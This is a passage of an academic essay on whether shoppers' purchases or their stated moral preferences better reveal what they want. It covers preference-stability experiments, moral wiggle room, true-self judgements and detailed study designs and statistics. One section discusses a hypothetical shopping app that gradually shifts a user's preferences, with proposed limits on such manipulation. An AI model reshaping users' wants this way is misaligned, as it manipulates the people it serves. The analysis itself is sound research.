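Defining what a person wants as what they would want if fully informed doesn't settle how to weigh values that conflict, and people who learn the same facts in a different order might end up with different values. On a small scale, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers considered moral cases affected which principles they endorsed. We could defer to the person's present views about how to reflect, but those can also conflict or be mistaken. Asking the idealised self which method was right is circular, because the method used may have shaped the answer,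 just as a successfully brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is a person considering whether to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but they now judge by a vampire's standards. Having a child can be similar, and Harman's cases of people who are later glad of a bad choice raise the same difficulty. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to find out who they would become. That may help the person deciding, but it doesn't tell a researcher whether to trust the earlier self or the later one.

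Working on a poultry farm for a summer might be transformative, and so might giving up meat and finding a new circle of friends, but buying a different pack of chicken normally is not.

### Discovery, replacement or noise

Suppose a shopper says in January that they want three of every ten packs of chicken they buy to be higher-welfare, and in June says eight. They may have discovered what they wanted all along, in which case the June answer was also true in January. What they want may have changed, in which case each answer was right when they gave it. Or their answers may vary from day to day, in which case a researcher would do better to average several answers than to trust either one.

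Other people's opinions don't reliably show which of these happened. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with about 800 people. Participants were more likely to say that a change had revealed someone's true self if it was morally good than if it was bad or neutral. An observer may therefore call the shopper's June answer a discovery only because they approve of it.

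Repeating a question can at least show how much of the change in people's answers is noise. Boerstler and colleagues analysed two studies, with 19 and 52 people, in which each person took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about which patient should get a kidney, but only 86–88% of the time in controversial cases.

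Haste does not seem to explain the difference. People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. When asked to confirm their choice, they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. So slowing these people down and letting them correct slips would probably not have made their answers stable.

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports a larger study of the same kind. It had 1,410 participants, and the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart on average. In each one, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose one patient from each pair. The patients differed in eight characteristics, such as dependants, years of life gained and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people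 would not recognise them.

Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average. This response instability was lowest when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient. But someone can give the same answer for different reasons, so the team also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session. They had the models from two sessions predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients, then calculated

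Model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the two models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. If they agree on 85% of pairs when chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.7.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions increased (correlation −0.12). This decline is better evidence that people changed than the overall level of stability is. A model fitted to 60 unstable answers is imprecise, so two models of the same person will differ somewhat even if the person has not changed, but that imprecision should not grow with the time between sessions.

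The researchers divided people at the median on each measure and found different patterns in the four groups.

| Answers | Model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few characteristics and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more characteristics, but also narrowed down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many characteristics, with little change |
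| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many characteristics and gave them very different weights over time |

People who narrowed their focus may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of reading about eight characteristics. Their choices would look the same either way, so the team concludes that researchers also need to know people's reasons.

Among the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, some changes seem to have lasted. For three of the four sessions tested, a model trained on that session became significantly less accurate as people answered later questions. Noise alone would make a model inaccurate, but would not make its accuracy decline over time. Carelessness may also have contributed to the instability, because this group answered faster than the people whose answers were unstable but whose models were stable.

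People with stable answers did not always know what had influenced them. Some participants also rated how much each characteristic had influenced their answers. Those with stable answers relied on few characteristics but said that more had mattered, and their ratings differed most from the fitted weights. The evidence for a difference between the groups was borderline (p = .05).

### How much the sceptics' evidence shows

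Most of the instability occurs in hard cases, so many wants may still be settled. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much priority each person gave each patient. In controversial cases, answers were more stable when the two priorities were further apart (correlation 0.54). The Boltzmann model predicts this pattern even for people whose preferences never change. With β = 1, someone with a fixed utility difference of 2 picks the better of two options about 88% of the time, which is close to what people did in the controversial cases.

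People are also more likely to notice when a stronger opinion is reversed. In the experiment by Hall and colleagues, they were more likely to notice a reversal if their original rating had been more extreme. Politically active participants noticed more reversals on current issues than on abstract principles. But people still missed 31% of the reversals of the highest and lowest possible ratings. Reversing an extreme rating also changes it more, since a 1 becomes a 9 but a 4 becomes only a 6. People may therefore have noticed the size of the change rather than its conflict with a firm opinion.

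Evidence that choices are stable in easy cases is less reassuring for a study that compares behaviour with stated moral preferences, because such a study focuses on cases where the two conflict, and these may often be hard. A choice can be hard because its options are difficult to compare rather than nearly equal, so a great deal may be at stake even when someone keeps changing their mind.

A second reply is that we can compare the two signals without knowing one exact volition, because a range of reasonable answers can still rule some out. Bernheim and Rangel's procedure works this way, ranking two options only when a person's acceptable choices agree, and Thoma notes that it avoids the precision fallacy for this reason. For the shopper whose receipts imply one higher-welfare pack in ten and whose moral survey implies eight, the midpoint is 4.5. If different fair ways of reflecting lead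 the shopper to answers between five and seven, the whole range is above the midpoint, so the survey is closer whichever answer we use. If they lead to answers between three and six, the range crosses the midpoint and neither signal is closer overall.

Researchers can also separate noise from lasting change by asking the same question many times. If a person gives one answer with probability p on every occasion, independently of earlier answers, the chance that any two answers differ is

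Disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

If a person independently gives one of two answers with probability p = 0.88 each time, any two of their answers will differ 21% of the time, whether they are ten minutes or ten months apart. If the person changes their mind halfway through the study and gives the other answer 88% of the time from then on, two answers from the same half still differ 21% of the time, but answers from different halves differ 79% of the time. Disagreement that grows with the time between answers is therefore a sign of lasting change, though it doesn't show whether the person discovered an old want or acquired a new one.

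### Judging a change from its end

An AI system that helps someone for years may change what they want, so its developer has to decide whose judgement of the result should count. Kanwal and Tran propose judging the whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, including how the person's preferences changed, and θ_T is what they prefer at the final time T. D measures how dissatisfied they are at that point, compared with other courses that were readily available, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the developer will allow. Kanwal and Tran call this condition reflective endorsement.

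Suppose a shopping app gradually moves someone from wanting higher-welfare chicken in eight packs out of ten to wanting it in two. In December they are happy with the cheap chicken and with how the year went, though the prospect would have appalled them in January. The app passes the test because the test uses their December view. This assumes that the later self has the authority to judge for the earlier one, which is reasonable if the shopper discovered what they wanted but not if the app replaced it. The result also depends on the date chosen, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge, because the same shopper might have objected in June.

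Besides this condition, Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, and would forbid it from making the person's factual errors worse. These limits would catch some manipulation, but somebody still has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Their framework is a theoretical sketch, and they leave open how to measure D.

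Another approach avoids choosing a standpoint. Kanwal and Tran describe a proposal by Carroll and colleagues to accept only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. They object that a system following this rule would often do nothing. For a shopping app, doing nothing could mean repeating last week's order, which would favour behaviour over the moral survey.

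### Evidence that would move each side

The most useful evidence would come from having similar shoppers think through their choices using different but equally fair processes. Researchers could randomly vary the order of the arguments, the host of the discussion and the kind of practical experience, then question everyone again months later. If the groups ended up with similar wants, even where receipts and survey answers had conflicted, sceptics should become less confident that the answer depends on the process. Researchers would still have to check whether a bias shared by all the processes had produced the agreement. If well-informed groups settled on different answers and each remained content with its own, people who believe in a single volition should become less confident in that belief.

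Researchers could also test whether people return to their old preferences after a disturbance. They could show some shoppers a false record of their survey answers, reveal the trick, and follow their orders for several months. A lasting change in orders would support the view that the test had created the preference. A gradual return to the old orders would suggest that the shoppers had a settled preference before the test, although habit could also explain the return.

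Neither experiment would answer every objection. Carlsmith could accept that all the routes reached the same result and still ask why that result should bind the person now. If the routes disagreed, defenders of a single volition could say that they were not ideal enough. If they would say this about any disagreement, they should stop presenting volition as something an experiment could find.

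## Whether moral wording in the test favours one signal

Even a shopper whose wants are settled may describe them differently depending on how a researcher asks. The wording of a regret test can determine whether behaviour or stated moral preferences appear to be the better signal, and any other criterion that relies on asking the shopper carries the same risk.

People disagree about whether moral wording brings out what someone cares about most or what they want to be seen to care about. On the first view, a shopper at the shelf thinks about price and dinner, and a question about right and wrong reminds them of something they value more but seldom think about while shopping. On the second view, a morally worded criterion would share an error with the moral survey and so agree with it whatever the shopper wanted. Keeping answers private might not solve this, because people also want to think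 well of themselves. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review evidence that people make choices and process information in ways that protect their view of who they are.

### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argues that neither answer has to be a mistake. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many more would have gone to the resort, yet nearly all thought the government should not allow it to be built. Sagoff explains this by saying that people have preferences as consumers, about what they would enjoy, and separate preferences as citizens, about what their community should do. A citizen's preference is a judgement the person can defend with reasons, and the amount they would pay does not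 measure it.

By this account, the receipts show what the shopper wants as a consumer, and the moral survey shows what the same shopper wants as a citizen. Moral wording changes which of these the criterion measures, rather than biasing it. A developer could therefore have a shopping app follow the receipts and a system that advises on farming law follow the survey.

Sagoff's distinction works well when the two signals are about different decisions, such as what to buy and what to ban. It helps less when a shopper says "I ought not to buy this", because the statement and the purchase are about the same decision. The shopper still has to buy one pack or the other, and the distinction does not determine which preference should take priority.

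### Moral answers and real conduct

If moral questions bring out what people care about most, people's answers should be at least somewhat related to what they do when it matters. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, the researchers multiplied the remaining money by a random amount, up to ten times, so a participant could go home with £200. The other volunteer was working with the researchers, and participants watched a recording of the shocks on screen. But participants had met the volunteer and felt a mild shock themselves, and the team excluded four people who doubted the set-up.

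Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. They kept £1.53 on average, compared with £12.52 in the real version. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

Some of the gap may come from the form of the question, though it also seems to show that people give moral answers easily when they don't have to act on them. The description offered a choice between spending the £20 to stop all the shocks and keeping the money. The reported average and spread match what the team would have found if two people had kept everything and the other 24 nothing. In the real version, people could compromise, and they paid an average of 37 pence per shock.

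FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version more realistic in steps, first with a longer description, then with 20 separate decisions on a computer, and finally with everything in the real version except the money and the shocks. People kept more at each step. The 15 people in the last version kept about as much as those with real money, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small.

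This result counts against the view that people gave generous answers for show. Participants in the last version could have looked generous for free, in front of researchers and after meeting the volunteer, but did not. The short description probably misled people because it left out the details that make the decision hard. The experiment therefore counts against stated moral preferences when the question gives as little detail as a typical survey item. It does not establish that participants wanted to trade someone else's pain for money, because the questionnaire afterwards covered whether they felt responsible and believed the set-up, but not whether they stood by their choices.

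What people do can also differ from their moral answers when they have nothing obvious to gain. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, asked 208 participants whether they would sacrifice one person to save five in a series of imaginary dilemmas. Some then had to decide for real whether to let five mice receive an electric shock or give the shock to a single mouse instead, while the others only imagined this decision. No mouse was shocked, but participants did not know that.

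People's answers about sacrificing a person did not predict what they did with the mice. Those who only imagined the mice were twice as likely as those who faced real ones to leave the single mouse alone and let the other five suffer. Real behaviour was therefore closer to a respectable moral principle, harming as few animals as possible. This counts against using stated moral preferences to predict behaviour, and against assuming that behaviour is a more selfish signal than statements are. The hypothetical answers did predict how people felt and thought about the real decision, so a statement might capture part of what a person cares about without predicting what they do.

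Moral judgements can change when a situation becomes real. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, people judged whether someone in a small game show, either a player or an audience member, should press a button. When the researchers staged the show instead of describing it, the effect of the person's role reversed, and more people thought a player should press the button than thought an audience member should. The answers a shopper gives in a survey at home may likewise differ from the moral view they would hold on a poultry farm.

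### Generosity that people would rather avoid

Suppose a shopper buys higher-welfare eggs whenever a friend is with them. An analyst would count those receipts as evidence of concern for hens, but the shopper may only dislike looking mean. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) tested for this kind of pressure in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* by sending fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before with the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed.

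A warning should lead people who enjoy giving to be at home, and people who give only because they hate refusing to stay away. Without a warning, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by 9% and the flyer with the box by 23%. The plain flyer did not change how many households gave, but the box cut giving to a local children's hospital by 28% and giving to an unfamiliar charity in another state by 40%. Almost all of the fall was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household in the whole experiment sent money by post or online, which suggests that few people avoided the door because they preferred to give without talking to a stranger.

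DellaVigna and colleagues model the discomfort of giving a small amount g to someone at the door as

s(g) = S · (g_s − g) when g is less than g_s, and 0 otherwise

g_s is the smallest gift that removes all the pressure, and S is the discomfort that each dollar given towards it relieves. They estimate that refusing the local charity outright caused discomfort equivalent to losing about $3.80. If a $10 gift removes the pressure, each dollar given relieves 38 cents of discomfort. A householder who values a dollar in the hospital's hands at 70 cents gives nothing unless asked. When someone asks at the door, giving a dollar is worth 70 + 38 cents, or $1.08, to them, so they give $10 and end up $3 worse off than if nobody had knocked. A householder who cares nothing for the hospital still refuses, because each dollar given would bring only 38 cents of relief.

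In this example, the donor does care, but less than the donation suggests. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the fundraiser. This counts against inferring preferences from behaviour in the cases where behaviour looks most admirable.

People can also avoid moral pressure by not finding out how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) offered participants either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When both people's payments were visible, 74% chose the equal split. Another version hid the stranger's payments, which had an even chance of being swapped, making the $6 option better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out. About half did not, and when the payments had not been swapped, only 37% chose the equal split.

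Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with envelopes of cash, so that not even the researchers knew who had chosen what. Learning the other person's payoff now took no extra effort. The share choosing the equal split still fell, from 78% to 22%, although only 27 people made these decisions. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

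That conclusion may be too strong. Someone who doesn't click, even out of boredom, knows only that the stranger will get $1 or $5 with equal chances, an average of $3 under either option. Taking the extra dollar therefore looks harmless. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) separated the motives by having 878 people make several kinds of decision over ten days. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% left the charity's payment hidden. But 20.4% also did so when dividing money between two charities, where they had nothing to gain. Even when one option was plainly better for a charity and no worse for anyone, 13.5% did not look.

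*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), an experiment with 6,421 people, found that only about 21% of those who left the charity's payment hidden when their own money was at stake fitted the self-serving pattern. This 21% looked at the payment in the other situations, and were generous when they could see it but selfish when they could avoid seeing it. The experiment also found that image matters less than researchers might have expected.

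*Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions and found that 40% of people avoid information about how their choices affect others. Voting does not prevent this avoidance. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* compared individual choices with votes in an experiment about climate harm. In every setting, people chose selfishly more often when the harm to others was not visible from the start.

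Dana and colleagues' experiment is evidence against relying on behaviour, because the same people might look fair or selfish depending on whether they have to click to see the information. It also gives some reason to doubt a shopper who says they care about hens but never reads the label. Yet a shopper who goes out of their way to avoid a film about poultry farms is probably not indifferent to hens, since an indifferent person could watch it comfortably. In tho Pesch and colleagues' study, the self-serving participants scored between those who always gave and those who never did on a standard measure of concern for others.

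This complicates the test of informed choice. Like the visible payments, a briefing keeps people from avoiding the information, so it may pressure shoppers as well as inform them. If they buy the higher-welfare pack only when a researcher has just described the cages, they could be acting on a want they had neglected or trying to escape discomfort.

### The good self as the true self

Asking what the shopper *really* wants, deep down, may not avoid these pressures, because people tend to give a moral answer even though the question contains no moral word. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* repeated experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014). Participants attributed an average of 2.7 out of four good changes to a person's true self, compared with 2.1 out of four bad ones.

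What counts as good depends on the judge. Some of the changes moved someone towards conservative values, such as patriotism, and others towards liberal ones, such as protecting the environment. On a nine-point scale of how far a change revealed the true self, conservatives rated the conservative changes 6.6 and the liberal ones 5.6, while liberals rated the conservative changes 4.9 and the liberal ones 6.1. The two groups read the same descriptions and leaned in opposite directions, so they cannot both have judged the person's wants accurately, even if judges are often right because people's deepest wants are usually good. In a further experiment by Newman, Bloom and Knobe, participants favoured the good side as the true self whether it was a belief or a feeling.

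The experiments in *The Head, Heart, and Soul* more closely resemble a conflict between purchases and survey answers. About 1,200 participants read about someone who favoured one option on gut feeling and the other after careful thought. Some options were neutral, such as buying a sandwich, and others were bad, such as stealing one. Participants gave slightly higher average ratings for whether the person authentically preferred to act when the person's gut feeling was to act (3.44) than when careful thought led to that choice (3.18). Whether the act was bad made a much larger difference, with average ratings of 2.63 for bad acts and 3.98 for neutral ones.

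People's views of where authentic wants come from also depended on which source favoured the bad act. When gut instinct favoured it, an estimated 51% said that careful thought revealed the real preference and 15% said gut instinct did. When careful thought favoured it, 46% said gut instinct and 15% said careful thought. Few people seem to hold as a general principle that the morally better preference is the authentic one. When another 200 people were asked what reveals a person's authentic preference in a moral decision, 56% chose gut instinct, 30% careful thought, and 11.5% whatever is good or right.

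A developer therefore cannot settle the comparison by asking relatives or paid raters what the shopper really wants. Raters who think factory farming is wrong will tend to pick the survey answers, and raters who think concern for hens is sentimental may pick the receipts. Asking shoppers about themselves does not avoid the problem. In *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, people were less willing to accept a bad act as an authentic preference when they imagined themselves in the situation (2.31) than when they imagined someone else (2.95).

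### One question in three wordings

If the moral survey does better, each side of the dispute can explain the result in its own way, so researchers need to vary only the wording. They could recruit shoppers whose receipts and survey answers conflict, let them think about the conflict, and ask each which pack they want an app to order from now on. A random third would first read "Think about what is right", another third would read "Think about what matters to you", and the rest would see no introduction.

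Keeping the question the same for all three groups matters because a shopper could truthfully give different answers to "Which pack do you want?" and "Which pack *ought* you to buy?" It also deals with Sagoff's point, because everyone is deciding about their own shopping, not the law. The personal version should avoid phrases such as "deep down" or "your true self", which the authenticity experiments suggest would turn it into a second moral version.

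| Moral wording favours | Personal wording favours | Neutral wording favours | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Survey | Survey | Wording does not explain the survey's win |
| Survey | Receipts | Receipts | Moral wording favours the survey |
| Survey | Survey | Receipts | Any prompt to think about values helps the survey, or the neutral question leaves habit in charge |
| Receipts | Receipts | Receipts | The receipts win despite any help the survey gets from moral wording |

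Existing experiments suggest that wording will have some effect. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, the same people put more weight on the greater good when they chose an action than when they judged it morally (3.93 against 3.41, about a third of a standard deviation). The effect may not go the same way for everyone. A laboratory experiment described by UniDistance, a Swiss university, found that prompting people to state their moral views made their later choices less selfish but more polarised, because some believed in equality and others in efficiency. Because a moral question could change later answers, each shopper should see only one version. The researchers should also count people who skip the question or rush it. Vu suggests that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and so encourages them to avoid the issue, though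 this still needs testing.

Suppose that 70% of shoppers choose the higher-welfare pack after a moral introduction and 40% choose it without one. The majority choice then depends on the wording, so a study that used only one wording could be misleading. The choice made without the introduction isn't necessarily closer to what people want, because the introduction may have reminded them of something they care about, or it may have made them want to look good. To help separate these explanations, researchers could ask everyone to choose again a few months later, in private, with no introduction and with their own money. If the share in the first group has fallen to about 40%, the moral wording had only a temporary effect. If it is still near 70%, those shoppers were doing more than trying to look good on the day, although the introduction may have created a new preference rather than revealed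 an existing one.

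## Study designs that can compare the two signals

The three-wording experiment varies only how a researcher introduces one question. A fuller study of food shoppers could also vary what they know, apply several criteria to the same people and check whether the results last.

### Measuring both signals for the same purchase

A study could begin with twelve weeks of receipts from a shopping app. The receipts should cover several foods, such as eggs, chicken, pork and milk, because a shopper's purchases and answers to moral questions may agree on one food and conflict on another. The app should also vary prices at random. *Carrot, stick, or both?* (2025) reports a campus canteen experiment in which people were grouped by six weeks of purchases, and price changes shifted meal choices even among habitual meat eaters.

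The moral survey should ask about the same purchases, because people often buy products they would vote to ban. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) studied this in a laboratory with real food and real money in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*. Some participants chose a snack made with eggs from caged hens and also voted to ban such snacks. A thesis on the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, reports that the data did not strongly support any of the explanations the team tested. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) compared votes on California's ban on caged eggs with egg purchases. They found that the gap depended on the price difference between caged and cage-free eggs and on how concern for animals varied among consumers.

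Because voting and buying are different decisions, the survey should ask something like "Which of these packs ought you to buy if the higher-welfare one costs $1.50 more?" The analyst would use the shopper's receipts to predict which pack they would take at that price difference.

Both signals also have to come from the same people. Suppose receipts favour the higher-welfare pack for 30% of people in one group, and survey answers favour it for 70% of people in a similar group. The two signals could then conflict for between 40% and 100% of people. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, derive limits of this kind for a harder problem, estimating what causes people's choices. They note that researchers often keep surveys separate from decisions so that the questions don't influence what people do. Collecting the receipts before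 the survey avoids this problem and still lets researchers match each person's purchases to their answers.

A single survey answer may reflect a shopper's odd day, which twelve weeks of purchases would average out. For a fairer comparison, the researcher could ask each moral question on three different days and use the majority answer.

### Choosing the cases

Only cases where a person's behaviour and stated moral preferences conflict can show which better tracks what that person wants. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) makes a similar argument about computer models of human vision. If two models classify an image differently, a person's answer must count against at least one of them. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six models of how people judge differences between faces. On faces selected to make the models disagree, one model matched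 people's judgements significantly better than the other five. But the paper treats accuracy on such faces as a way to compare models, not as an absolute measure of how good they are.

Cases where a shopper's survey answers and receipts conflict can show which signal matches the criterion more often, but not how often either matches it overall. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, each consisting of one shopper and one food, and the signals conflict in 200 of them. If the criterion matches the survey in 120 conflicts and the receipts in 80, the survey matches the criterion 4 percentage points more often across all 1,000 cases, whatever happens in the other 800. But the survey's overall match rate is 84% if the criterion matches the shared answer in 720 of those 800 cases, and 60% if it matches in only 480.

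Medical researchers have overestimated the accuracy of new tests by rechecking only the samples on which the new and old tests disagreed. *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) describes a study of 324 samples that compared a new chlamydia test with cell culture. Judged by culture alone, the new test detected 87.0% of infections. Using another test to settle the ten disagreements raised the figure to 92.3%. But when the researchers applied that test to every culture-negative sample, they found two infections that both original tests had missed, and the figure fell to 82.8%.

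Checking every agreement would be expensive, so Alonzo and Pepe suggest checking a random sample and weighting the results. The shopper study could apply its criteria to every conflict and to a random tenth of the agreements, counting each sampled agreement ten times.

### Running the comparison

The researcher would randomly assign shoppers to six groups, one for each combination of introduction (moral, personal or neutral) and level of information. Half of the shoppers given each introduction would learn how both kinds of farm operate and answer questions to check that they had understood. The other half would read a text of the same length about unrelated facts and receive the farm information after the study.

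Everyone would then place an order with their own money. This order is the informed-choice criterion in the informed groups, and in the other groups it shows how often people repeat their usual purchase. Suppose that, where receipts and survey answers conflict, orders match the old receipts 70% of the time without the briefing and 55% with it. The receipts still predict orders better than the survey answers in both groups, but the briefing has shifted orders 15 percentage points towards the survey answers.

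Next, shoppers would see their receipts and moral answers side by side and could revise either, both or neither, with one click per change. This stage has to come after they place their order, because seeing the conflict could affect what they buy.

A random group would instead see a reversed principle, such as "You ought to buy the pack from the farm that gives its animals less space". This would measure how willing people are to follow whatever is on the screen, as the control rules did in the gambling experiments. If 40% change their orders to fit their own principle and 15% change them to fit the reversed one, only the 25-point difference is evidence that the survey tracks what they want. Another random group, with its own control group, could deliberate online instead of reflecting privately.

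For the next three months, the app would choose each shopper's preselected pack at random, as in the coin-toss design. Shoppers would then place another private order, with no introduction, and say whether they would make their original choice again.

The researcher should fix the number of shoppers and reflection sessions in advance. If the researcher instead tests the data after each fifth of the sample and stops at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a winner when the signals are equally good rises from 5% to about 14%.

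### How many shoppers the study needs

Let p be the share of conflicts in which the criterion sides with the survey. If neither signal is better, p is 0.5. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent conflicts needed is roughly

n = (1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

If the true share is 60%, this gives about 194.

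That figure assumes that people answer the criterion question the same way every time. If 15% of answers flip at random, a little more than in the controversial kidney cases, the observed share falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 57%. The difference from 50% shrinks from 10 points to 7, so the number of conflicts needed rises to about 398. Asking three times and using the majority answer would reduce it to about 252, provided the flips are independent and people don't repeat an answer they remember.

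Several conflicts from one person are worth less than the same number from different people, because a shopper who sides with the survey on eggs will probably do so on chicken too. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of conflicts per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With four conflicts each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. The study then needs 637 conflicts instead of 398, which 160 shoppers could supply.

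If 30% of shoppers drop out, the researcher has to start with 229 shoppers. If the share who gave enough valid answers were as low as in the larger kidney study, the researcher would have to start with about 560.

Recruiting more people does not remove the bias if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose 160 of the 229 shoppers finish and 96 of them, or 60%, mostly side with the survey. Among all 229, the true figure could be from 42% to 72%, depending on the 69 who left. Shoppers who feel guilty about their purchases may be especially likely to leave, so money may be better spent paying people to finish than recruiting more.

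Testing the effect of wording takes a much larger study. To detect a difference between 60% of conflicts favouring the survey after the moral introduction and 50% after the neutral one, with the same rate of flips, each wording group needs about 796 independent conflicts. With four conflicts per shopper and 30% dropout, the study must start with nearly 1,400 people across the three wordings. The same study can also test the effect of information, because half of each wording group receives the briefing.

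### Estimating accuracy from three imperfect measures

Researchers who count how often each signal matches a criterion are assuming that the criterion is correct. They can instead treat both signals and the criterion as imperfect measures, and use the agreement between each pair to estimate how accurate each one is.

Code an answer as +1 if it favours the higher-welfare pack and −1 if it favours the factory-farmed one. The product of two answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't, so an average product of 0.42 means that they agree in 71% of cases. A measure that matches the shopper's volition with probability q has a score of

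a = 2q − 1

A measure's score is 0 if it is no better than guessing and 1 if it is perfect. If the measures make their errors independently, and each is equally likely to be wrong whichever pack the shopper wants, the average product of two measures equals the product of their scores.

Suppose the average products are 0.42 for the survey and the receipts, 0.30 for the survey and endorsement after reflection, and 0.35 for the receipts and endorsement after reflection. Multiplying the two averages that involve the survey and dividing by the third leaves the square of the survey's score:

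Survey score = √(0.42 × 0.30 / 0.35) = 0.6

A score of 0.6 means the survey is right 80% of the time. The same method gives 85% for the receipts and 75% for endorsement after reflection. The averages have to include cases where the survey and the receipts agree as well as cases where they conflict. In conflicts alone, their product is always −1, and the formula would give both an accuracy of 100%, which is impossible when they always disagree.

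*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses groups of three in this way to estimate the accuracy of noisy labels for training machine-learning models. Medical researchers have been evaluating tests without a perfect reference, or gold standard, for longer. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests are enough if researchers use both in two populations with different disease rates.

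Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Another study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis found similar rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. That would be doubtful in a comparison of ordinary shoppers with members of an animal charity, because charity members who want the cheap pack may be less willing than ordinary shoppers to admit it.

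Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that a study of only one population needs at least three measures unless the researcher makes further assumptions. Three yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations, which give seven independent proportions. These are just enough to estimate seven unknowns, namely how common the condition is and how often each measure errs in each direction. This version suits a study of shoppers better than the simple formula because moral answers probably don't err equally in both directions. Someone who wants the cheap pack may well say they ought not to buy it, but someone who wants the higher-welfare pack has little reason to say they ought to buy the cheap one.

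Both versions still need a normative assumption. A squared score of 0.36 could come from a score of 0.6 or −0.6, so the data would look the same if all three measures usually pointed to the opposite of what people want. Hui and Walter's equations have a similar pair of solutions, and researchers choose between them by assuming that the established test is useful in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with inferring wants from behaviour. The tuberculosis researchers could also check their estimates against laboratory cultures, but there is no equivalent check for what a shopper wants. If the three measures agree because they all reflect how shoppers like to see themselves, the calculation will estimate how accurately they measure that self-image instead of what shoppers want.

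The formula can also give impossible estimates. If a signal has an average product of 0.6 with each of two other measures, and those two have an average product of 0.3, the signal's estimated accuracy is 105%. Nutrition researchers use the same calculation with correlations and call it the method of triads. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* (Bennett, Landry and colleagues, 2017) attributes impossible values to chance or to a false assumption, often that the errors are independent. One extension of the method, which uses two biological markers, requires 2,000 to 3,000 people.

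Nutrition researchers often report a questionnaire's accuracy as a range. *Relative Validity and Reproducibility of a Semi-quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire* gives a range of 0.45 to 0.68 for the questionnaire's measure of folate. The lower limit is the measure's correlation with a blood test, and the upper limit is the triad estimate. For sodium, the range was 0.12 to 0.46. A study of shoppers should likewise report the plain agreement between measures beside any estimate of their accuracy.

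### When measures share an error

Suppose a wish to look good affects both the survey answers and what people endorse after reflection, so that the two agree in 72.5% of cases instead of 65%. Their average product then rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The true accuracies are still 80% for the survey and 85% for the receipts, but the formula now gives 87% for the survey and 79% for the receipts. A rise in agreement of just 2.5 percentage points would have made the two estimates equal.

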